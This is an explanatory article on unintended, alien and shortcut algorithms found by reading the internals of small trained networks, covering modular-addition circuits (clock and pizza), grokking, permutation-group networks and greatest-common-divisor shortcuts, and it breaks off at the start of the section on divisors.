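# Unintended algorithms in learned models whose solutions can be read

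## What it means to read a learned solution

In machine learning, a person sets a task, supplies examples and picks a training method, which produces a model that answers new cases by a procedure nobody wrote. Most such models are too large for anyone to follow, but some are small or structured enough that a person can trace how an input becomes an answer. The procedure is sometimes not the one the designers had in mind. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, describe a model that reports how often each symbol occurs in a short list. The model, which they converted to Python code, scored 100% on its test set. Given seven copies of the symbol 4, the code counts to seven correctly but then returns six, because its list of possible answers stops at six.

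### What training leaves open

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each meant to lower the error on a collection of examples, the training set. The probabilities with which different inputs turn up in training make up the training distribution. The designers then measure accuracy on a test set of examples they held back, usually from the same source and distribution. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a run, so two runs that differ only in their seed differ only by chance. On a harder counting task, Lee and colleagues found that the share of test inputs answered correctly ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% depending on the seed. Test accuracy can also rise suddenly long after the network has fitted its training set, an effect called grokking.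 In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) credit Power and colleagues with first reporting it.

The training error depends only on the model's answers, so any weights that give the right answers on the examples do equally well, whatever procedure they implement. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on the internals of neural networks, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

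Suppose a designer wants a model that returns the larger of two whole numbers, and trains it on ten pairs: (12, 47), (83, 25), (31, 64), (90, 18), (56, 72), (44, 29), (67, 38), (15, 51), (78, 86) and (23, 11). At least three procedures fit all ten pairs, but they do not all give the same answer for an eleventh pair, (9, 12).

| Procedure | Correct on the ten pairs | Answer for (9, 12) |
|---|---|---|
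| Compare the two numbers and return the larger | 10 | 12 |
| Add the numbers, add the gap between them, and halve the total | 10 | 12 |
| Return the number with the larger first digit | 10 | 9 |

Comparing the numbers is the **intended algorithm**, the procedure the designer expected the model to learn. Any other procedure it learns is an **unintended algorithm**, whether or not its answers are right. The halving rule is always right because, if *a* is the larger number, *a* + *b* + (*a* − *b*) is 2*a*, and half of that is *a*. It is an **alien algorithm**, an unintended algorithm that is correct, or nearly so, by a method people would not normally use for the task. The first-digit rule is a **shortcut**, an unintended algorithm that agrees with the intended function on most training inputs and fails on some others. All three rules give the right answer for every pair of two-digit numbers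 with different first digits, so testing the model on a million such pairs would not expose the shortcut.

The vocabulary of shortcuts and intended solutions owes much to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which demonstrates the problem with a tiny network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Three rules fitted the data: the shape of the object, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and the location. People would go by shape. The network went by location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but was reduced to random guessing once the objects moved. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, could not have taken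 this shortcut, so the choice of model limits the possible solutions, as the data does. They also concede that which rule counts as intended depends on the observer. This is true of every such case, because "unintended" describes a relation between a model and somebody's expectations, and the label means little where nobody had a clear expectation.

Their definition of a shortcut is slightly narrower than the one above. It requires a solution to perform well on test data like the training data and fail on data that differ systematically from them. The counting program with the missing label failed on an input that had a permitted length and permitted symbols but had not come up in the sampled tests. The wider definition also covers such failures.

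### Same answers, different insides

Machine-learning researchers usually call this looseness underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses the word for any training set-up that can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data, and documents cases, from medical imaging to genomics, in which such models behaved very differently outside the training domain. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes defining it by the number of ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions outside the training distribution. This definition compares only predictions, so it counts the first-digit rule as a separate solution but the comparison rule and the halving rule as one, since they give the same answer for every input.

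Separating those two requires looking inside the model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one item at a time, whose task was to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers copied internal values from one input's computation into another's to find the smallest group of units that carried the odd-or-even information. This group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. They also built a pair of noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one a plain chain, whose outputs have identical probabilities at the moment of response. Setting the input and recording the output at that moment cannot distinguish the two, however many trials are run, but recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20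 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Networks can differ internally and still run the same algorithm, though. A network that spreads the odd-or-even information over three units may well carry out the same update as one that uses two. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small networks, identical except for their seeds, to predict the next symbol from a simple random process with four states. Their weights ended up almost entirely different. Yet in each network a three-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional internal state was enough for the task, and accuracy fell to chance without it. Inside that part, all three networks had reproduced the dynamics of the random process. An algorithm is therefore a less detailed description than a set of weights, one that gives the steps so that another person could carry them out. Runs differ in their algorithms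 less often than in their weights, but it does happen. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which small changes to the settings and starting weights led networks to learn different methods for the same sum.

### The parts of a transformer

Researchers have done much of their close reading on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, letters or digits, and replaces each with a list of numbers, its **embedding**. The list also carries information about the token's position. The model then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component.

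**Attention heads** move information between positions. At each position a head computes a query and compares it with a key computed at every position it is allowed to look at. The better the match, the larger the weight; the weights add up to one, and the head returns the correspondingly weighted average of a third quantity, the values. A **feed-forward layer**, also known as an MLP, works on each position separately. It mixes the numbers in the list, puts each mixture through a simple non-linear function (the units that do this are the neurons) and mixes the results again. Both kinds of component add their output to the running list and leave the old contents in place. If *h* stands for the lists at all positions, one layer computes

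*h*′ = *h* + attention(*h*), and then *h*″ = *h*′ + feed-forward(*h*′).

After the last layer, a final table of weights turns the list into **logits**, one score for each possible answer, and the highest score gives the model's prediction. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. Because each entry in it is a sum, they can examine how much each component contributed to a given logit, which is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of study.

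In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and examined how one of them closes a string. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The model's first feed-forward layer derives two signals from the embedding of a quotation mark. The first is positive for either type of mark, and the second is positive for double and negative for single. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, this head attends to the opening mark and copies its type forward, which raises the logit of the matching mark. The whole **circuit**, meaning the subset of the network's components that carries out a given computation, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It is roughly what a programmer would have written,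 which shows that learned solutions sometimes match the intended one.

### Routes to a reading

A **reading** is an account of the procedure a model carries out, drawn from its weights, code, tree or rules. Researchers produce readings in several ways, some of which leave more guesswork than others.

Reverse-engineering works backwards from a finished network's weights and internal values, and it is slow. Gao and colleagues made their models easier to interpret by forcing most weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. This made the circuits for their test tasks roughly sixteen times smaller than those in an ordinary network of similar quality, but each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand still took about a researcher-day. Ordinary networks take more work because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues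 explain.

A reading of a learned solution is at first only a hypothesis. The standard test is **ablation**, which means removing or freezing a component to see whether the model's output depends on it. An experimenter can set the component's activity to zero, hold it at its average value, or substitute its value from a different input. Ablating a circuit should destroy the behaviour if the circuit is necessary for it, and ablating everything else should leave the behaviour intact if the circuit is sufficient. Nanda and colleagues applied both tests to a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. They had concluded that the network represents numbers through waves of a few particular frequencies. Removing those frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. That result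 is hard to explain if the reading is wrong about which frequencies the network uses. A reading is **faithful** if it matches the model's internal computation as well as its outputs.

Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. One reason is redundancy. When Schiffman kept training modular-addition transformers under a penalty on large weights, the number of internal dimensions sufficient for the task stayed steady, but the number that had to be removed before accuracy fell to chance kept growing, because the networks had accumulated spare copies. So if ablating a component changes nothing, the component may be irrelevant or it may have a backup.

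Other models are readable by construction. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the input, a rule list is a set of if-then statements tried in order, and an additive model sums separate contributions, one for each input feature, which a person can plot. These models need no reverse-engineering because the model as written is the procedure. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes a transformer designed to be readable in the same way. Each attention head matches named variables using a fixed table, copies a value from a single position (a variant counts the matches instead) and stores the result in its own slot. During training, each of these choices is a blend of options that gradually narrows to one. A mechanical translation then turns the network into an equivalent Python program. Such a program can still be hard to understand. Lee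 and colleagues extracted two for ranking symbols by frequency, each more than 2,000 lines long, and could explain particular errors but did not recover the full method.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract code from small transformers trained without such constraints. RASP is a programming language whose basic operations mirror attention and feed-forward layers. A direct translation of the network is faithful but grows exponentially with the size of the model, so they prune it by ablation and accept a shortened program if it matches the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. The method often produced short programs for models that generalized to inputs longer than those in training, but it failed for models that did not. Huang and colleagues suspect that those models rely on more tangled mechanisms.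 If so, this method will find sound algorithms more readily than shortcuts, and the solutions people have read so far are not representative of those that training produces.

Automated search can produce code directly, without a network. An evolutionary search, for instance, keeps a pool of candidate programs, scores each on a set of examples, and makes new candidates by altering or combining the best. But the score still depends only on the programs' answers, so a program that exploits a quirk of the examples can score as well as one that solves the task.

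Researchers can also work out what a model does without examining its weights. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers, which the textbook method, Euclid's algorithm, does by repeated division. Charton tested selected pairs and used the mathematics of divisibility to work out that the models answer with the largest number from a limited list that divides both inputs. For numbers written in base 10, the list contains 5 but not 15, so a pair whose true answer is 15 gets the answer 5. A rule like this predicts the model's mistakes, which many readings of weights do not, but it cannot establish how the network reaches its answers. Charton proposes that the base-10 model uses the last digits of each number. The outputs fit that proposal, but they would also fit any other internal method that gave the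 same answers.

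## Unexpected but correct methods for modular addition and group multiplication

The one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed adds two numbers modulo 113 by placing them on a circle and rotating. The more obvious method is to add them and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The form of the input helps explain why the network learned rotation. It receives the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, with nothing to show that 5 follows 4, so it has to learn their arrangement from examples. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the trained network answered nearly all of the others correctly.

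### Addition by rotation

The method uses a few **frequencies**. At frequency *k*, the number *a* corresponds to the angle *wa* on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle exactly *k* times. The computation has four steps.

1. The embedding supplies the coordinates of both numbers on the circle: cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention and feed-forward layers turn these into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
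3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which equals cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). This is largest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer.
4. The logit for *c* is a weighted sum of these cosines over all the frequencies in use.

No step subtracts 113. An angle that passes a full turn is back where it started, so the wrap-around comes free.

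The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 is small enough to work by hand. At frequency 1, each step of one is a turn of about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is 102.9 past a full turn. That is the angle of 2, the correct answer. In coordinates, 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. With equal weights on frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the seven candidates score as follows.

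| Candidate *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone is enough to pick out the right answer, which scores 1, while the neighbouring candidates 1 and 3 score 0.62. At modulus 113 the neighbours would score 0.998, and a little noise could make one of them score highest. Candidates close to the right answer at one frequency are far from it at another, so adding frequencies widens the gap between its score and theirs.

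Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and removing them left the network at chance. If the logits are sums of cosines at these frequencies, the weights from the neurons to the logits should contain only ten independent patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Ten such patterns reproduced the weights with an error of less than 0.55%. Restricting the neurons' activity to the ten corresponding directions halved the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Deleting only those directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

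The evidence also supported the middle step. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for at least 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing the neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. This interpretation does not explain the other 79 neurons, which fit no such formula, or about 5% of the variation in the logits. The network generally did better without these unexplained parts, so they look more like noise than a second method.

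### How the circuit forms

The network grokked. Its accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Knowing the final algorithm made it possible to look for its circuit earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss with only the five final frequencies kept, which measures how well the circuit would do on its own. They also tracked the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, which measures how well the network could still do from memory.

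Training went through three phases. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training pairs, and the five frequencies contributed nothing. The circuit then formed gradually until epoch 9,400. During this phase, removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to the training answers, though the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. In the cleanup phase, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and the test loss suddenly fell. The jump in test accuracy therefore marks the end of a gradual process. Weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, drives this process because rotation fits the training data with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks did not grok, and with enough training data the delay disappeared.

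Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, gave a tenth of a simpler network's training pairs random labels and varied the strength of weight decay. With no decay, the network learned every training label but got none of the test pairs right. With a decay of 0.0001, it was nearly perfect on the correctly labelled training pairs, the randomly labelled ones and the test pairs. At 0.0005 it still generalised but no longer fit the random labels, and at 0.001 training failed to converge. In their analysis, a neuron survives only if its random starting weights favour one frequency enough for it to outgrow the decay.

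The same work explains why the patterns that grow are waves. When the first number is fixed at *x*, the table that matches each second number to its answer is a shift by *x*. All such shifts have the same eigenvectors, patterns that a shift only multiplies by a constant, and these are waves of different frequencies. Early in training, each frequency therefore grows or shrinks almost independently of the rest. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that chance determines which frequency dominates a given neuron. They prove that, for small starting weights, it is the one that begins with the largest size and the best match between the neuron's input and output waves.

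That match involves the **phase** of a wave, meaning how far along its cycle it starts. In a network that adds correctly, each useful neuron has three waves of weights at the same frequency, one for each input number and one for the answers. The phase of the answer wave is the sum of the phases of the two input waves. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) looked for this relation in networks that could not yet add. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 neurons, and the task was addition modulo 97. Swaroop read off each neuron's frequency and phases, then built a new network whose weights were perfect waves with those values.

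Some of the networks were trained on data with 30% of the labels wrong. They never grokked, and their final accuracy on held-out pairs was 0.40%, but the idealised networks built from them reached 95.8%. For networks trained on clean data, Swaroop took the weights from when training accuracy first reached 99%. Those networks got 0% of held-out pairs right, while their idealised versions got 85.2%. Applying the procedure to random weights gave only chance accuracy, about 1 in 97, so the procedure alone does not create the ability to add.

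The reconstruction does contribute a good deal to the accuracy, however. Swaroop also built networks of the same width from scratch, with random phases constrained only so that each neuron's output phase was the sum of its input phases. These scored 98.5%. The failing networks therefore mainly supplied this phase relation, while the reconstruction supplied the clean shape and equal size of the waves. When Swaroop kept the learned sizes and offsets at the memorisation stage, accuracy fell to between 37% and 63%, depending on the share of wrong labels. The result is also in slight tension with the finding that the final frequencies did not contribute to performance during memorisation, but the two studies used different architectures, and a relation can be present in the weights before it has much effect on the answers. Swaroop's conclusion that grokking "sharpens" an existing algorithm is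 reasonable if it refers to the weights, but a network with 0.40% accuracy is not carrying out that algorithm in any useful sense.

### Clock and pizza

Rotation is one of at least two ways to use the circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and named the method above the "clock", because people use it to work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. Step 2 of the clock requires multiplying a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the input and multiply the values it moves. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights so that every position counted equally, attention could no longer multiply the coordinates, and the network learned a different method, the "pizza".

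The pizza uses the point halfway between *a* and *b*. Averaging their coordinates gives

cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)).

The direction of this midpoint depends only on *a* + *b*, except that it flips to the opposite side of the circle when the first factor is negative. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the region nearest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name. Finding the slice requires absolute values, which remove the flip. The network uses the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*, which turns the half-angle back into the full one. Feed-forward layers compute absolute values easily because their usual non-linear function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so the outputs of two neurons with inputs *x* and −*x* add up to |*x*|.

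The two methods give different logits at each frequency:

- clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm's confidence depend on how far apart the two inputs are. If they lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to no slice. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Using more frequencies fixes this. In the modulus-7 example, 5 and 2 are nearly opposite at frequency 1, where the factor is 0.22, but at frequencies 2 and 3 it is 0.90 and 0.62. Summed over all three frequencies, the right answer scores 1.75 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.22.

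The formula also helps identify which method a network uses. Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to a single circle and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, while the clock formula explained about 75%. That network's accuracy fell to zero for input pairs at particular distances, as the extra factor predicts, but the ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on distance. Another test compares how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The pizza method uses only the average of the embeddings, so the responses should be identical. Their similarity was 99.4% in the constant-attention network and 33.4% in the ordinary transformer.

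Zhong and colleagues blended learned attention with constant attention in varying proportions to see what determines which method a network learns. Networks with mostly learned attention used the clock, and those with mostly constant attention used the pizza, with a sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to use the clock. The researchers suggest that extra width strengthens the feed-forward layer more than it strengthens attention. Some networks near the boundary may use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others.

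Every network in this comparison reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, so accuracy could not have revealed the difference. The comparison leaves out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed their strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. Even for this task, the two well-understood methods may not be the most common ones.

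### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza are two implementations of a single algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem allows one sum modulo a large number to be replaced by several sums modulo its factors. For example, a sum modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, can be found from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the sum is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on, and also one of 10, 23, 36 and so on, and the only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

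A neuron tuned to one frequency can provide this kind of remainder. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, for example, the neuron's wave repeats every six numbers, so it responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6. Such a set is a **coset**. With modulus 67, which is prime, the same wave peaks every 6.09 numbers. The numbers that strongly activate the neuron no longer share an exact remainder, but they lie near regularly spaced points, and McCracken and colleagues call them an **approximate coset**. Each frequency narrows the answer to one such set, and the right answer is the number that best fits all the sets.

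On this account a network needs few frequencies. If it picks *m* of them at random for modulus *n*, then with probability at least *ρ* the right answer beats every rival by more than *δm*, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1).

For modulus 113, with *ρ* = 0.9 and *δ* = 0.1, six frequencies are enough, and a modulus of a million would need only 13. The transformer described at the start of this section used five. When McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and networks without attention over a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. It made little difference whether the modulus was prime, so the networks do not seem to rely on its exact factors even when it has them. The exception to the logarithmic growth is a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns all of the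 roughly *n*/2 available frequencies.

Whether clock and pizza are the same algorithm depends on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. The comparison is fair for the overall strategy, but treating them as one algorithm omits the factor |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|, which determines which inputs go wrong when the network loses some of its frequencies. Describing them as two algorithms is therefore more useful for predicting failures.

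The pizza's weak spot reappears in the account that He and colleagues give of how neurons combine. Their main network had 512 neurons, more than enough for its task of adding modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency and one input phase *φ*, with an output phase of 2*φ*. If squaring replaces the ReLU, which makes the algebra tractable, a neuron's contribution to candidate *c* is proportional to

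cos²(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × {cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) + 2cos(*wc*+2*φ*) + cos(*w*(*a*+*b*+*c*)+4*φ*)}.

The first term in the braces is the signal, and the other two are errors that vary with *φ*. In a wide network, the neurons at each frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel while their signals add up. He et al. describe this as a majority vote among biased voters.

With every frequency represented, the squared factor produces false peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*. When 5 and 4 are added modulo 7, these fall on 3 and 1. In suitable units, the correct answer, 2, scores 2.5, the two false peaks score 0.75 and all other candidates score −1. The correct answer therefore still wins, and training increases its margin by scaling up all the scores.

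This account predicts that if the phases are evenly spread, only the symmetrical part of the non-linear function matters, the part that treats positive and negative inputs alike. This prediction is hard to arrive at otherwise. To test it, he and colleagues took a network trained with the ReLU and swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square and the eighth power. With the cube, which has no symmetrical part, it fell to about 4%, roughly what guessing among 23 answers would give.

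### The dispute over permutations

The numbers in modular addition form a **group**: a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The permutations of five objects form another group, called S₅, which has 120 elements. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters. Researchers train networks on this task much as they do on addition. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), for instance, uses 40% of the 14,400 pairs for training and the remaining 8,640 for testing. The test pairs are new combinations of permutations that also appear in the training pairs.

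Two groups of researchers examined networks with the same architecture on the same task and disagreed about what the networks had learned. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a generalisation of the rotation method based on **representations**, which assign a matrix to every element of a group so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with one representation for each frequency. Chughtai and colleagues argued that, for other groups, the network looks up the matrices of *a* and *b*, multiplies them, then multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of each candidate *c*. The score of *c* is the trace of the final matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when *c* is the right answer. For rotations, the trace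 is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), so the earlier method is a special case.

For a network trained on S₅, the traces of two representations, called sign and standard, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. The sign representation records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses four-dimensional matrices. Replacing the logits with their best approximation from these two lowered the test loss by 70%. The embeddings consisted almost entirely of the same two representations, and ablating them destroyed performance. Other runs and other groups led to different selections of representations, in no consistent order. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a family of methods, but that it is unpredictable which one a particular network will use.

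Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and found no matrix multiplication, except for the sign of a permutation, where the matrices are just 1 and −1. They interpret the neurons as testing narrow conditions on where objects end up. For example, one neuron tests whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. If the first permutation moves this object to place *i*, and the second moves the object in place *j* to place 1, the combination passes this test exactly when *i* = *j*. The first permutation contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's input for *i* = 1 to 5, and the second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for *j* = 1 to 5, so the two contributions cancel only when *i* = *j*.

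Any other total means that the object has gone elsewhere. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a second neuron with all signs reversed detects those. Both neurons are silent when the object lands in place 1, and one fires otherwise, which counts as evidence against every permutation that would put it there. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and together the answers identify the permutation. The permutations that send a given starting place to a given destination form a coset of a subgroup, a smaller group inside S₅, which gives the method its name. The networks also used other subgroups, for which the questions are less intuitive.

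Such different readings fit the same networks because counting correct placements produces the same scores as multiplying matrices and taking the trace. The trace for the standard representation equals the number of objects that the true product and the candidate send to the same place, minus one. The right answer agrees with the product on all five objects, and a candidate that differs by one swap agrees on three. Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication, including the pattern in the logits and the ablations, fits their reading equally well.

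Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the permutations of six objects. In over 99% of neurons, the activity was to some degree concentrated on the cosets of a subgroup. Removing the other neurons did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Changing the neurons' inputs and activation function gave stronger evidence. Reversing the sign of both inputs had no effect, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero, as expected if the two must cancel. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which removes the need for a second neuron, kept accuracy at 100% and reduced the loss. The matrix account does not predict this improvement. Stander and colleagues also point out that subgroups and representations do not match one to one. A circuit for the same subgroup appeared under different representations in different runs, though it behaved identically.

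Their case against literal matrix multiplication is strong, but it does not explain why the weights line up so closely with representations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that the network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. For the standard representation of S₅, the set has five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. For permutations of four objects, it can have four, at the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from the set. The weights therefore do contain the representation, but the network never has to multiply general matrices, because permuting a few vectors is enough.

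Wu and colleagues call their account a step towards unification, and it explains observations from both sides. When they turned the competing accounts into proofs about accuracy, only theirs gave a useful guarantee, which was at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Their account may miss something in the remaining networks.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this picture with a proof. It shows that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single one of the basic representations from which all others are built. The proof assumes that the network squares its neurons' inputs and trains on every pair of group elements. Each neuron also retains only a rank-one piece of the matrix, meaning that a single column and a single row determine all its entries. The weights that Wu and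 colleagues describe have this form. However, many such pieces could still add up to a full matrix product, so the proof does not show which of the rival readings is correct. The paper also extends the majority-vote account from modular addition to all groups in which the order of multiplication does not matter.

McCracken and colleagues suggest that networks solve both addition and permutation tasks by narrowing the answer down to overlapping sets, since exact cosets are a special case of the approximate cosets they describe. They prove this only for modular addition and conjecture that it extends to other groups.

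### From attention patterns to theorems

In all these cases the researchers already knew the mathematics and used it to interpret the network. In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead worked from the network to the mathematics. They studied the symmetries of the plane tiled with equilateral triangles, which form an infinite group. Three reflections, written here as 1, 2 and 3, generate the group, so any symmetry can be written as a string of these digits. Different strings can describe the same symmetry. For example, 121 has the same effect as 212, and 11 does nothing. Given a string, the network had to say which digits can come last in a shortest string for the same symmetry. In another version of the task, it had to say which digits can come first.

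The model was a transformer with one attention layer of four heads and one feed-forward layer. It did best when every string was in a standard form, meaning the shortest string for its symmetry, with ties broken by dictionary order. On these strings, which were up to 36 digits long, it reached nearly 100% test accuracy on the version of the task about first digits. Most of the test strings' shorter prefixes also appeared in training, but in one run about 7,300 did not, and the model got all of those right too.

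Grigsby and colleagues then examined which positions the final position attended to. In the task about last digits, attention followed a pattern of alternate positions, which suggested a rule that they then proved. In any shortest string of at least two digits, the last digit can always come last, and the only other candidate is the digit before it. Reading every second digit backwards from the last gives a sequence, and the other candidate can come last exactly when two consecutive digits in that sequence are equal. For 12132, the sequence is 2, 1, 1. The repeated 1, at the left of the string, means that 3 can also come last, and rewriting confirms this: 12132 becomes 21232 and then 21323.

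In the task about first digits, the model's attention concentrated on the beginning of the string. The corresponding theorem is that the first six digits of a string in standard form determine the answer, regardless of the string's length. The model remained accurate when the researchers hid everything after the fifth digit.

Grigsby and colleagues proved both results without the model's help. They think experts probably know these results, but they found no explicit statement of them in the literature. Attention patterns are weak evidence about how a network computes, because they show where information could come from but not what the network does with it. This weakness matters less here than in the dispute over permutations, because the proofs hold whether or not the model uses either rule. A standard procedure for this group, a finite automaton that Brink and Howlett described in 1993,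 also gives the answers, though neither theorem follows from it immediately. Grigsby and colleagues have not yet extracted the model's circuit, so the model could be using that procedure, the new rules or something else.

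## Shortcuts in arithmetic and number theory

A model can score well at finding the greatest common divisor of random pairs of whole numbers while getting most of the possible divisors wrong, as the transformers that Charton trained on this task did. This is possible because small divisors are much more common than large ones. The greatest common divisor is *k* with probability 6/(π²*k*²), so it is 1 for about 61% of pairs and 2 for another 15%. In addition modulo 113, every answer is equally common, so a network that gets only some answers right does badly on a random test.

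### Greatest common divisors

Charton's main models had four layers. Each took in two numbers between 1 and a million, written as digits in some base *B*, and produced their greatest common divisor in the same base. The base changes the input considerably. For example, the pair (160, 120) is written as 1, 6, 0 and 1, 2, 0 in base 10, but as 5, 10 and 4, 0 in base 30. The models trained on newly generated pairs throughout, so they had no fixed set of examples to memorise. Charton scored each model on 100,000 random pairs, and also counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 it got right on a separate test in which those divisors were equally common.

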